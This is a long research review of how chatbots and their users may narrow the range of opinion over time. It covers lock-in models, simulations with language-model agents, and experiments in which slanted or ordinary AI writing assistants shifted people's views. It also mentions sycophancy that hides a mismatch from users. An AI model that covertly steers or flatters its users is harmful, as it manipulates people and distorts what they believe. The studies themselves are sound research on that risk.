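In their setup, each user makes one noisy measurement per step. A belief consists of an estimate and a precision, which is the reciprocal of the variance and expresses confidence. To combine two independent beliefs, Bayes' rule adds their precisions and averages their estimates, weighted by precision. The model combines users' beliefs this way, and each user then combines the model's belief with her own measurements.

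The model's answer already includes what the resident reported earlier, so it is not independent of her own view. She mistakes it for new confirmation, becomes more confident and reports that confidence back to the model, which counts the same evidence again.

People may discount what they hear. Let m be the fraction of each user's stated precision that the model accepts, and u the fraction of the model's stated precision that each user accepts. With n users, Qiu and colleagues find that false beliefs lock in when

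n × m × u > 1.

This example has 100 residents and, for simplicity, a model that makes no measurements of its own and replies within the same round. If precision is the number of measurements, a resident's stated precision after round t is the t measurements she has made herself, plus n × m × u times her stated precision in the previous round.

| After ten rounds | m = 0.1, u = 0.05 (product 0.5) | m = 0.2, u = 0.1 (product 2) |
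|---|---|---|
| Measurements the resident has made | 10 | 10 |
| Measurements all residents have made | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Measurements her stated confidence would require | 18 | 2,036 |
| Weight of the model in her belief | 44% | 99.5% |

In the first case, the model's weight levels off at 50%. New measurements continue to have an effect, so everyone's estimate approaches the truth. In the second case, stated confidence roughly doubles every round, while the evidence grows by only one measurement per person. After ten rounds, each resident is more confident than all 1,000 measurements together could justify. New evidence soon has almost no effect, and the first round of measurements determines half of the final answer, the second a quarter and the third an eighth.

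In this theorem, a belief is "false" if its error never reaches zero, even if the error is small. If a single measurement is typically off by 10 percentage points, the 100 residents in the second case would lock in an answer that is typically off by about 0.6 points, which would be fine for most purposes. Lock-in does much more harm if the early measurements share an error, for instance because everyone checked the tills during a month of roadworks. Qiu and colleagues' model assumes independent errors, so it leaves out this case.

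The printed theorem also contains a slip, as it states that each person's private estimate fails to converge on the truth. A private estimate is the average of that person's own measurements, which converges on the truth whatever the model does. The theorem is clearly meant to be about aggregate beliefs, which combine a person's private measurements with what they have learned from others. The proof in the appendix defines the error in terms of the aggregate belief, and a figure showing the threshold also refers to collective beliefs. Read this way, the theorem agrees with the calculation above.

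### What the threshold means for the range of opinion

If the question has one true answer, everyone ends up agreeing on that answer below the threshold and on a different one above it. Expressed opinion narrows completely in both cases, so a measure of spread alone could not distinguish successful learning from lock-in.

The result is different when people's experiences point to different answers. A café by a cycle path may gain from a car ban while a furniture shop loses, and their owners can both be right about their own streets. Suppose each resident's measurements centre on her own value instead of a common one. Below the threshold, her long-run belief becomes

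(1 − b) × her own value + b × the average value, where b = n × m × u.

This is the formula for the first city, whose residents kept their private views. On questions where people have grounds to differ, a product below 1 narrows opinions only partly. A product of 0.5, for example, leaves a quarter of the variance. At a product of 1 or more, b reaches 1 and all the differences disappear.

Whether the threshold is crossed depends heavily on the number of users. With m = 0.2 and u = 0.1, more than 50 users are enough, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions would far exceed that. Qiu and colleagues caution against this reading in a footnote, because people tend to trust a source less, relative to its size, as the group behind it grows. A poll of 5 million strangers may influence someone less than a private talk with five friends.

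If the model gives each of its n users a weight of 1/n, then n × m × u equals u. Lock-in would then require people to trust the model's stated confidence more than their own evidence, however many users there are. The answer therefore depends on whether a chatbot sounds more certain because more people have told it the same thing. The theorem doesn't establish this, and real chatbots don't state a precision for users to discount.

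In the mathematical model, nobody knows about the feedback loop either. If the language model subtracted its own earlier answers from users' reports before pooling them, it would count each measurement once and the problem would disappear. This is hard in practice because a developer who collects a forum post can't see which sentences its writer got from a chatbot. Still, complete ignorance is an extreme assumption. Qiu and colleagues mention two forces against lock-in that their mathematics leaves out, fact-checking and abilities that models acquire without learning from people.

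Letting trust vary doesn't prevent lock-in by itself. In an extension where the weights differ between users and change slowly over time, lock-in still follows as long as the sum of the products of each user's two weights stays above a constant greater than 1.

### A separate assistant for each person

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, consider a society in which each person has an assistant that learns from that person alone. The assistant keeps a picture of its user's values and updates it at each step:

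new picture = (1 − λ) × old picture + λ × the user's current values.

The assistant pulls the user's values towards its picture of them with strength b, which the paper calls alignment strength. The world pulls them with strength w towards the values that suit current conditions. Acquaintances pull the user's values towards their own, and there is some random variation.

Suppose conditions change at a steady rate. Leaving acquaintances and random variation aside, the user follows at the same rate but some distance behind, and her lag, in steps of drift, is

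(1/w) × (1 + b/λ).

With the default values (w = 0.05, b = λ = 0.1), her lag is 1/0.05 = 20 steps without an assistant and 40 with one. The assistant's picture of her is always 10 steps out of date, so it pulls her back towards her earlier preferences. The world's pull is strong enough to offset this and still move her forward only when she is twice as far behind.

An assistant that learned faster would add less lag. With λ = 0.5, the lag would be 24 steps. Under steady change, though, any assistant that exerts some pull and learns at a finite speed still adds some.

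Users in this model would have trouble noticing this, because their willingness to use the assistant depends on how well it matches them, not on how well either matches the world. At the default rate of change, even a 10-step-old picture of a user's values is close enough to keep the predicted probability of use at about 99.8%. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and add that sycophancy would hide even that small mismatch, making the trap harder to escape.

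The slowdown can spread to society if institutions follow public opinion. Suppose institutions move towards the average citizen's values with strength 0.05. In the paper's formula, society without assistants then changes at half the speed that outside conditions alone would produce. With assistants at the default settings, it changes at a third of that speed.

None of this narrows the range of opinions. A delay that affects everyone equally changes when average opinion moves, but it can leave the distances between people the same. If the world stops changing, each assistant catches up with its user and no longer pulls on their opinion. A cyclist and a shopkeeper with separate assistants would each end up with the opinion they would have held without one.

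### When personal assistants stop being separate

Tomašev and colleagues warn that subcultures may merge, but in their basic model the merging comes from people influencing one another. In a simulation with ten groups and random social ties, the groups merged into one. When people instead replaced their ties every ten steps with ties to the ten others whose values were closest to theirs, separate clusters formed. In the model, the assistants' strength does not affect where a population ends up in a stable world, although strong assistants can make it take longer to get there.

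Extending the model to give assistants something in common changes the result. In one extension, every assistant also moves towards a fixed set of values chosen by the developer. In another, assistants learn from one another's output. The table shows both for two groups whose circumstances favour opposite values, +1 and −1. It uses the default strengths and, for social influence, assumes that each group hears only from the other. The developer's values are at 0, and an assistant that follows them gives them as much weight as its user's.

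| What connects the two groups | Where they end up | Variance left between them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with or without personal assistants | +1 and −1 | 100% |
| Social influence | +0.33 and −0.33 | 11% |
| Assistants that also follow the developer's values | +0.50 and −0.50 | 25% |
| Social influence and the developer's values | +0.25 and −0.25 | 6% |
| Assistants that learn almost entirely from one another | +0.33 and −0.33 | 11% |

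In the last case, the two groups never communicate, and each person deals only with her own assistant. But the assistants have become practically the same, so they have the effect of one shared model with a pull of 0.1.

Today's products are probably closer to these connected cases than to fully separate assistants. A chatbot may remember that a resident cycles to work, but it answers her and the shopkeeper with the same underlying model, which the developer trained on data from many users and on its own guidelines. Memory can protect the differences between people only to the extent that it outweighs what the assistants share. The paper does not estimate that balance for any real product.

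Qiu and colleagues raise another objection to personalisation, that it replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. By their own threshold, this is less likely than it sounds. With one user, the threshold becomes m × u > 1, so the user, the assistant or both must give the other's stated confidence more than full weight. If it did happen, each resident could become certain of a different wrong answer about shops' takings. The city would keep a wide range of opinions, but residents would no longer revise them in response to evidence.

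Whether slowing changes in people's values is bad depends on how the world is changing. Tomašev and colleagues measure success by how well people's values fit current conditions, and acknowledge that this measure treats every change as worth following. If public norms were turning against a minority's rights, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect that minority.

Carroll and colleagues describe this as a choice between a person's past, current and future selves. An assistant that learns only from the record follows the past self's preferences. One that adapts instantly doesn't pull her back towards her earlier preferences, but it also doesn't resist when something else, such as another chatbot or a campaign, is changing them.

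## What do simulations with language-model agents show, and how far can they be trusted?

In the mathematical models, an equation determines how people respond to a chatbot. Some researchers use language models to simulate the people instead. Each simulated person, or agent, is a language model with a prompt that gives it an opinion and perhaps an occupation, and it replies in ordinary sentences. This makes it practical to study many rounds of retraining, since 200 rounds at GPT-4o's pace of major updates would take 40 years.

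### One hundred agents and one authority

Qiu and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind alongside their Bayesian model of lock-in. They used 100 agents, all running on GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. The topics were four opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post views for others to challenge:

- Public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's first election.
- Population decline is great for future generations.
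- The Citizens United ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics.
- Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

In each round, an agent presents its belief to an "authority", another copy of GPT-4.1-nano, which also sees beliefs from the rest of the group. The authority replies with a short statement of its own view. A prompt then tells the agent how much it trusts the authority, and the agent restates its belief in fewer than ten words.

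A larger model, GPT-4.1, placed every belief on a scale from 0 to 1 between two opposing statements. After 200 rounds, beliefs on all four topics had clustered near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg topic, the agents started in two camps with an average near 0.5 and ended around 0.9. Eight runs with different topics and starting beliefs gave similar results.

No model's weights changed during the simulation. The authority received the agents' beliefs only through its prompt, so each round was a conversation rather than a round of retraining. The simulation tests whether a group's views become more alike when a model keeps repeating them back.

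The prompts also push the agents towards agreement by describing the authority as an expert and the agent as keen to update, and by forbidding the agent to call the issue complex. In one published exchange, an agent started from the view that Ginsburg's pride had cost her her legacy. The authority answered that her decision to stay reflected resilience and dedication. The agent, which had only "slightly elevated trust" in the authority, then concluded that her resilience justified staying, a reversal few people would make after one short reply.

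The authority can also miss rare views, because the published prompts show it only five of the 100 beliefs at a time. If those five are drawn at random, a view that 5% of the agents hold is missing from 77% of the prompts.

The final beliefs were also less extreme than 0.1 and 0.9 suggest. At one end of the Ginsburg scale is the view that her refusal to retire was catastrophic, but at the other is only the view that it was a personal choice that doesn't diminish her legacy. Qiu and colleagues also report that some beliefs became more hedged over the rounds. The numbers are therefore good evidence that the agents ended up close together, but weak evidence that they became radical.

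A simpler version of the simulation suggests one possible cause. Fixed rules updated the agents' beliefs, and only the authority was a language model. The agents' average belief that Barack Obama was a good president rose from 0.5 to 0.89. Averaging their beliefs would have left them near 0.5, so the authority's own leaning probably caused much of the shift.

One way to check would be to have the same agents restate their beliefs for 200 rounds with no authority, but Qiu and colleagues describe no such run.

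### What agents do when left alone

Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, made this comparison for agents that talk to one another. They gave 25 agents occupations and starting positions on abortion, climate policy, immigration, and left-wing versus right-wing politics, with the positions split evenly between the two sides. The agents discussed one topic for ten rounds. In a matching solo run, the same agents saw only their own previous replies. A separate model scored each reply from −1 to +1.

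The researchers repeated this with three small open models and three kinds of network, and tried three ways of prompting agents to keep their differences.

| Condition | Average variance after ten rounds | Share of starting variance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.573 | 100% |
| Agents alone | 0.324 | 57% |
| Agents in groups | 0.113 | 20% |
| Groups, with a private reply first and advice to trust one's own view | 0.179 | 31% |
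| Groups, with each agent arguing from its occupation | 0.187 | 33% |
| Groups, with anonymous arguments from both sides and a devil's advocate | 0.226 | 39% |

Groups ended up less varied than the solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons, so interaction narrowed the range of positions. But the solo agents also lost variety, more than half as much as the groups did. Nearly all the solo loss came between the first and second rounds. Part of it may be due to the prompts, since only the first one told agents to match the strength of their wording to their position. Without the solo runs, all of the groups' loss would have appeared to come from interaction.

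All 21 runs that reached full agreement did so at one extreme, and in 53 of the 108 runs every agent with a stance ended on the same side. The groups were not compromising either, since averaging would have brought them close to neutral with equal numbers on each side.

The outcomes also varied a lot from run to run by chance. Fadel and colleagues ran each combination of model, topic and network with three random seeds and sorted the results into five categories, from full consensus to no loss beyond the solo run. All three seeds ended in the same category in only 8 of 36 combinations.

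None of the three prompting strategies prevented the loss of variance. Variance in the ordinary groups had halved by round 2.8 on average, and the strategies mostly delayed this by about one round. The strategy with private replies also gives a rough test of whether agents were only conforming in public. Their private replies ended up slightly less varied than their public ones (0.169 against 0.179), so they were not keeping different views private, though an agent's "private opinion" is only more generated text.

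### The model's own opinion

If agents' opinions become less varied without the agents hearing from anyone, something in the model or its prompts must be moving them. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*. They simulated discussions of climate change, vaccines and gun control among 30 agents, then tested which terms an equation needs to predict the agents' opinions. Adding a pull towards a fixed opinion, specific to the model and topic, reduced the error in predicting the agents' average opinion by up to 88%. Adding the agents' starting opinions hardly improved the predictions, although the prompts kept reminding the agents of them.

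For Llama 3.1 on gun control, with opinions running from −1 to +1, the fitted equation is roughly

next opinion = 0.669 × current opinion + 0.004 × neighbours' average + 0.038 × starting opinion + 0.289 × 0.85.

The last term is the pull towards the fixed opinion of 0.85. If the group starts out neutral on average, an agent that starts at −1 ends at about 0.64 and one that starts at +1 ends at about 0.87. The gap between them shrinks from 2 points to about 0.23, although they have almost no influence on each other.

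These agents are all pulled toward the same opinion, which removes variety. Experiments on groups of people support the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each person stays partly attached to her own starting opinion. But Probine and colleagues found that the weight on an agent's starting opinion never exceeded 0.04. Agents therefore seem to differ from people in how strongly they hold to their starting opinions, which determines whether narrowing stops or compounds.

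Probine and colleagues note that the fixed pull could reflect the prompts or the way they measured stance, so it may not be the model's opinion in any deep sense. The pull's strength relative to the neighbours' influence varied widely between models and topics.

Changing the model can reverse the result. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents debate in pairs whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Half the agents began by strongly agreeing and half by strongly disagreeing. An agent that accepted its partner's argument moved one step towards the partner's view on a seven-point scale.

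When the two camps were in frequent contact, agents running on Llama 3.2 drifted to the agreeing side within about 20 rounds. Agents running on Gemma 3 stayed split 50/50 for all 100 rounds, however much contact there was. The Llama agents were not following the majority, because "agree" still became the most common view when only 10 of the 100 agents agreed at the start and the two camps debated each other.

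Cau and colleagues then made one change to the prompt, telling each agent how opinions were distributed among its contacts. Gemma agents now shifted their opinions too, mostly towards agreement, provided that the camps were in frequent contact. A researcher who tested only Gemma could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether debate narrows opinion, depending on whether the prompt included this information.

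### Retraining as one group supplies less data

The agents' weights stay fixed in all of these simulations. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) did retrain the model in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. They studied a loop in which a model serves one group of users poorly, those users leave, and the next training set contains less of their data.

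One of their tasks resembles another team's GPT-2 news experiment. The model continued left-leaning and right-leaning American news articles, and its continuations became the next round's training data. The left-leaning group represented the poorly served users, and its share of the articles fell from 40% to 22% over three rounds. The amount of data each group supplied followed a preset schedule regardless of the model's performance, so the simulation assumes that users leave and tests what follows.

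The researchers either retrained the original model each round or kept training the latest version. As a control, they trained on human-written articles whose left-leaning share fell in the same way. The right-leaning share of output from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters changed as follows:

| Training text | Start | After three rounds, retraining the original model | After three rounds, training the latest version further |
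|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written articles | 55.9% | 60.9% | 59.8% |
| The model's own continuations | 55.9% | 64.9% | 71.4% |

Both rows have the same mix of groups, so the difference comes from using generated text. The effect of generated text was much larger when each version built on the last.

The left-leaning group's departure may have contributed little. In a test with Llama 2, the right-leaning share rose from 58.0% to 74.0% when that group shrank, and to 74.6% when it stayed at 40%. When the group started at 20%, the right-leaning share was 69.3% if the group shrank and 67.8% if it didn't. These differences are too small to show that users' departure drives the bias, at least over three rounds.

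The rise to 71.4% is mostly a shift in the average, since the entropy of the left/right split falls only from 0.99 to 0.86 bits. As in the GPT-2 experiment, the lack of random sampling may exaggerate the change, and the political labels become less reliable as the text becomes less coherent.

Two other tasks used different groups. In one, the model's preference for non-creative answers grew faster when requests for creative writing became rarer. In the other, on mathematics, the gap in accuracy between users with easy school problems and users with hard olympiad problems shrank, but mainly because the model got worse overall. So a measure of equality between groups can improve even when the service gets worse for everyone.

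The news result did not carry over to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and is closer to how developers train chatbots. With the left-leaning group shrinking as before, the right-leaning share fell from 63.1% to 61.3% when each version built on the last. However, the researchers chose the better answer in each pair only by how coherent it was. Simulated users with political preferences might have produced a different result.

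Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy based on rejection sampling, which means generating several answers and keeping only the best. The model wrote at least four continuations per article. A scoring rule favored coherent text and, with more weight, similarity to what the journalist wrote next. The method also took extra samples from the shrinking group. It reduced bias on the news task more than simpler selection rules or keeping all old data did, but keeping old data worked better on the creative-writing task.

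This remedy requires a human-written continuation for every article. A developer who collects a chat about the car ban has no record of what the resident would have read or written without the chatbot. Where such a text exists, the developer could also train on it directly. The result is best seen as further support for reference data, not as a way to do without them.

### When generated text crowds out other text

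A loop can also form without training. Many chatbots search for information before answering, so letters that residents drafted with a chatbot can turn up in its answers to later users.

Qiu and colleagues built a similar simulation before settling on their final design. Simulated users and a tutor, all running on small Llama models, shared a ranked list of 100 statements that represented the internet. In each round, users asked the tutor about a statement, added a new one, and could move one statement up or down the list. The program then deleted everything below the hundredth place.

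The list, which was limited to 100 items, began with varied moral claims, for instance about euthanasia, capital punishment and animal rights. In two of three runs, a single topic came to fill the list. In one run it was research integrity, and in the other it was the thalamus, a part of the brain. This lock-in disappeared when the researchers removed the limit. They concluded that the limit was the main cause and dropped the design.

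The abandoned version is still informative because real search tools have a similar limit. A letter calling for a full car ban may stay on the web forever, but a chatbot that reads only the top ten results won't find it if ten smoother letters rank higher. Whether rare views survive then depends on how the search tool ranks pages, and the researchers invented the ranking rule used in the simulation.

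### What a convincing simulation would need

The best argument for these simulations is that researchers can remove one part at a time, which they could not do with a whole city over decades. Removing the 100-item limit showed that one explanation was false. Running agents alone separated the effect of conversation from the agents' own drift, and using human-written articles separated the effect of generated text from that of a changing mix of groups.

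The main objection is that the agents differ from people in ways that favour narrowing. Within each discussion, all of them ran on the same model. They deferred to an authority after their prompts described it as an expert. They also had no experience outside the loop. Qiu and colleagues' agents never received new evidence, so their simulation can't test the threshold in the lock-in theorem, which concerns people who keep making observations. The simulation also made each agent's latest belief its starting point for the next round, as in the second city, and so built in the condition under which narrowing compounds.

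The results therefore show that narrowing can arise from ordinary sentences without an equation that imposes it. They can't supply a value of b for people. A simulation that could say more about real users would need several features that these lack or have only in part:

- It would retrain a model's weights each round on the agents' own text and ratings, with a known synthetic share, s.
- Each population would mix agents running on different models, so that they don't all drift towards the same opinion.
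- Control runs would include agents on their own and agents using a chatbot that is never updated. The second control shows how much of the narrowing requires retraining at all. In the two cities the answer is none, because the model stays at 2.35 throughout.
- Agents would have experiences outside the loop. The shopkeeper, for example, would receive her weekly takings, which might contradict the chatbot.
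- Agents could stop taking part because of how the chatbot treats them, and the researchers would also ask for their views without it. This would help to separate persuasion, silence and rewording.
- The strength of the agents' responses would come from experiments on people, and the simulation would then have to predict a human result that the researchers had not used to tune it.
- Researchers would repeat each condition with many random seeds and count the rare views that survive, as well as reporting the average and the variance.

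## Do people who use a model express a narrower range of views?

Unlike simulations, experiments on people can measure b, at least for one task in one sitting. But most were designed to test whether a model shifts the average answer, and few measured whether people's answers became more alike.

### One round of retraining with real people

The experiment closest to the full loop is about faces rather than politics. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on those 5,000 answers classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

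New participants then judged sets of faces. They gave an answer, saw the network's answer to the same set, and could change their own. Comparison groups instead saw answers from people who had studied the first group's answers, which the network had trained on. The researchers also misled some groups about whose answers they were seeing. The last two columns of the table count only participants' first answers to each set, before they saw another response to it.

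| Answers the group saw | What the group was told | "More sad" in those answers | Group's own "more sad", first block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's | They came from an AI | 65% | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| The network's | They came from a person | 65% | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People's | They came from an AI | 55% | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People's | They came from a person | 55% | 51.5% on average | no trend |

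Bias stayed about the same in the human-only chain but increased at each step in the chain that included the network. Part of the effect came from people knowing that they were dealing with an AI. Those who knew this changed their answer in 33% of disagreements, compared with 11% for those who knew they were dealing with a person.

The network amplified the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "sad", its bias was 3%. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of them "sad", it classified every set as sad. This is an extreme form of sharpening, and a chatbot that samples its answers in roughly the proportions it learned might amplify the bias much less.

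The results allow a rough estimate of b. Before interacting with the network, the participants in the first row called 49.9% of sets sad. Their average during the interaction was 56.3%, about 40% of the way to the network's 65%, and by the last block they had moved about 75% of the way. In another task, people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, alongside an algorithm that overstated it by 25 points. Their own estimates rose by about 2 points, and by about 5 in a longer follow-up, which puts b between 0.08 and 0.2. So b varies almost tenfold within one paper, and it is hard to say whether its value for a question about car bans would be nearer the high or the low end.

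An accurate algorithm improved people's judgement in the dots task, reducing their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In a follow-up where people used only the accurate algorithm, the average error fell by 3.6 points. If people's errors scatter around the right answer, smaller errors also mean that people agree more, which is an unobjectionable kind of narrowing.

Glickman and Sharot report averages, but they describe one experiment in enough detail to calculate the spread of answers. They asked 100 people which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager, then showed the treatment group pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. White men's share of the choices rose from 32% to 38%, and every other group's share fell. The entropy of the pooled choices dropped from 2.42 to 2.34 bits, equivalent to a drop from 5.4 equally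 popular answers to 5.1. Entropy hardly changed in the control group, which saw abstract patterns. The spread of answers itself therefore narrowed in the treatment group, though only slightly and after very brief exposure.

### Advice that goes against the majority

A model can shift people's opinions against the way they already lean, as well as further towards it. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people chose character traits to fit photographs of strangers. On their own, participants leaned towards traits that an earlier study had linked to the stereotype of the person's sex. They then repeated the task with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. Stereotypical recommendations strengthened the lean, and recommendations that went against the stereotype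 reversed it. The same happened when GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, expanded the traits into short character sketches.

In the second experiment, with 191 people, participants' choices showed 46% of the recommendations' bias when it reinforced the stereotype and 29% when it challenged it. Allan and colleagues conclude that reinforcing advice spreads more easily. The difference may come partly from the measure, which doesn't subtract participants' initial lean. If advice had a weight of 0.375 in both directions, and the initial lean toward the stereotype was 14% as strong as the recommendations' bias, the results would be 46% and 29%. They also found that people accepted challenging advice less often for men's faces but not for women's, so any real asymmetry may apply mostly to men's faces.

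The same b can widen or narrow the range of opinion, depending on where people begin. In the city, opponents of the car ban outnumber supporters by 60 to 20. A chatbot that favoured the ban would at first divide opinion more evenly, and would narrow it only after supporters had become the clear majority. A chatbot that opposed the ban would narrow opinion from the start.

Participants in these experiments had the recommendations on screen while they chose, so the results don't show whether they would have made the same choices alone the next day.

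### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the standard experiment on opinions themselves, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others had an assistant that completed their sentences and was secretly configured to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction.

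Laziness explains some of the effect. People who finished in under 160 seconds were nearly twice as affected as those who took four to six minutes. But the slower writers were affected too, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

The researchers then surveyed the participants, who answered without the assistant. In the control group, 35% said social media was good for society, 33% said it was not, and the rest were undecided. Among people who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said it was good. Opinions shifted less in the survey than in the writing, which suggests that the assistant partly changed people's opinions and partly changed only what they wrote.

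Jakesch and colleagues focused on the average opinion, but their survey also measured the spread. The control group was split almost evenly three ways, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. When 45% of a group give the same answer, the entropy can't exceed 1.54 bits, however the others divide, so opinion within that group did narrow slightly. Opinion may not have narrowed across the whole experiment, because the two assistants moved their users' opinions in opposite directions. Two popular chatbots with opposite slants could therefore make a city's residents more divided.

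One weakness of this design is that nobody recorded participants' opinions beforehand. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by mostly the same team, reports two experiments on 2,582 people. In the second, the researchers asked for people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking (described in Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). Opinions moved from that baseline towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not move.

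In the first experiment, about standardized testing, people's opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale. If they would otherwise have averaged near the middle, they moved about a quarter of the way to the end of the scale. Even the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions moved toward the assistant's position. People who read the same arguments as a list were affected less than people who received them while writing, so new information can't be the whole explanation.

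Most people did not notice the bias in the AI's suggestions. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference to how much their views shifted.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues write that attitudes "converged towards the AI's position", but this is not a finding about how widely views vary. If everyone shifted equally, the variance would stay the same. The range would shrink only if people further from the assistant's position moved more, as they do in the two cities.

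### Ordinary writing help

The assistants in those experiments were designed to have a slant, but most people use one that is supposed to help them say what they think. The main study in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested that situation with 1,501 British adults. Each person rated their agreement with a political proposition, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from one of those three inputs, and the person could edit it until it reflected their view. About 10,000 readers, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated both paragraphs on 29 attributes.

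Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases, most often because they thought it expressed their opinion better. But the AI-assisted paragraphs made writers seem more confident to readers, by 8 points out of 100, and more extreme in their politics, by 4.5 points.

The AI-assisted paragraphs were also more alike, and readers' ratings of them varied significantly less on 22 of the 29 attributes. The variance in ratings of the writer's confidence fell by 28% (the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5), mostly because the AI raised the low ratings. Writers who had seemed unsure gained 18 points, and those who had already seemed confident gained fewer than 3.

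These two findings have different implications for the range of views. If supporters and opponents of a car ban both sound more extreme, their written positions move apart, as in the example where two camps form. But moderate views are lost, because a letter from a resident who is mildly in favour and not very sure now sounds much like a committed campaigner's. The next model then trains on both letters.

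An experiment with an open question found the opposite shift, towards neutrality. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Among the heavy users, who let the model write much of the text, the share of essays that took no side was 69% higher than in the control group. These users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else.

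The findings most likely differ because the writers gave the model different starting points. Röttger and colleagues' writers had already chosen a position, and the model argued it more forcefully. Abdulhai and colleagues' writers could ask the model a question without stating a position, and chatbots tend to give balanced answers to such questions. If so, a chatbot would strengthen the views expressed by residents who already have an opinion on the car ban and lead everyone else to say that both sides have good points.

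In the essay experiment, the researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it, so the 27 heavy users may have been people with less to say on the subject. The evidence that their essays became more alike is that they cluster tightly on a two-dimensional map of the texts' meanings. Such maps don't preserve distances reliably, so the cluster suggests that the essays were similar but doesn't measure how much they varied. The researchers also infer that the essays misrepresent what people believed, but the questionnaires before and after asked about creativity and attitudes to AI, not about money and happiness.

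A second part of the paper avoids the problem that people who choose to use the model may differ from those who don't. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. They had three models revise the same drafts using the same comments. The students' revisions were small and changed the meaning in various directions. The models' revisions were larger and mostly changed it in the same direction, even when they were told to correct only the grammar. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. After a grammar edit, the essay said that America was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently and "truly reap their advantages".

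Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts. The evidence suggests that this reduces distortion but doesn't eliminate it. In Röttger and colleagues' study, the average distortion was about 10 points when the model was given only a rating or bullet points, and 5 to 6 points when it was given the writer's full paragraph.

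Warnings didn't help here either, nor did instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance. The researchers then had the model generate several paragraphs and used trained reward models to pick the one closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the added extremity by more than half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's version fell from 59% to 49%. If a developer trains on users' choices, those choices would favour the more distorting version, and the next round of training could undo the correction.

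The broader literature mostly concerns style. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence on language, perspective and reasoning. The evidence is most direct for language. Model-written texts vary less in style and vocabulary than human-written ones, which makes it harder to infer anything about their authors. Model-written college essays also resemble those of affluent applicants and differ less from one another. On perspective, many of the studies it discusses compare a model's own answers with people's, and find that the model gives mainstream opinions or captures only a group's average.

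None of this is direct evidence that people's opinions narrow. A shopkeeper and a cyclist could send the council letters with the same structure and cheerful tone but opposite demands. Sourati and colleagues describe the full feedback loop, in which people absorb a model's habits and pass them on, but they offer it as an explanation of how the separate findings fit together.

### Who measured what

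| Experiment | What the main result describes | Opinion asked for again without the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Glickman and Sharot | Average judgement | Yes, in the same session |
| Allan and colleagues | Average strength of stereotypes | No |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Average opinion, in writing and in a survey | Yes, after the task |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Average opinion in a survey | Yes, after the task |
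| Röttger and colleagues | Average and spread of readers' impressions | No |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Share of neutral essays, and style | No |

There is decent evidence that people's opinions move and that their texts become more alike, but these experiments barely test whether the opinions themselves become more alike. The experiments that asked people for their opinions again report averages, and the only one that measured spread did not ask again.

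### Edited posts in a network

AI rewording can also change the opinions of people who read the reworded text. In a further study by Röttger and colleagues, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the same writers' own paragraphs. For the paragraphs the AI had distorted most, the difference was 2.9 points.

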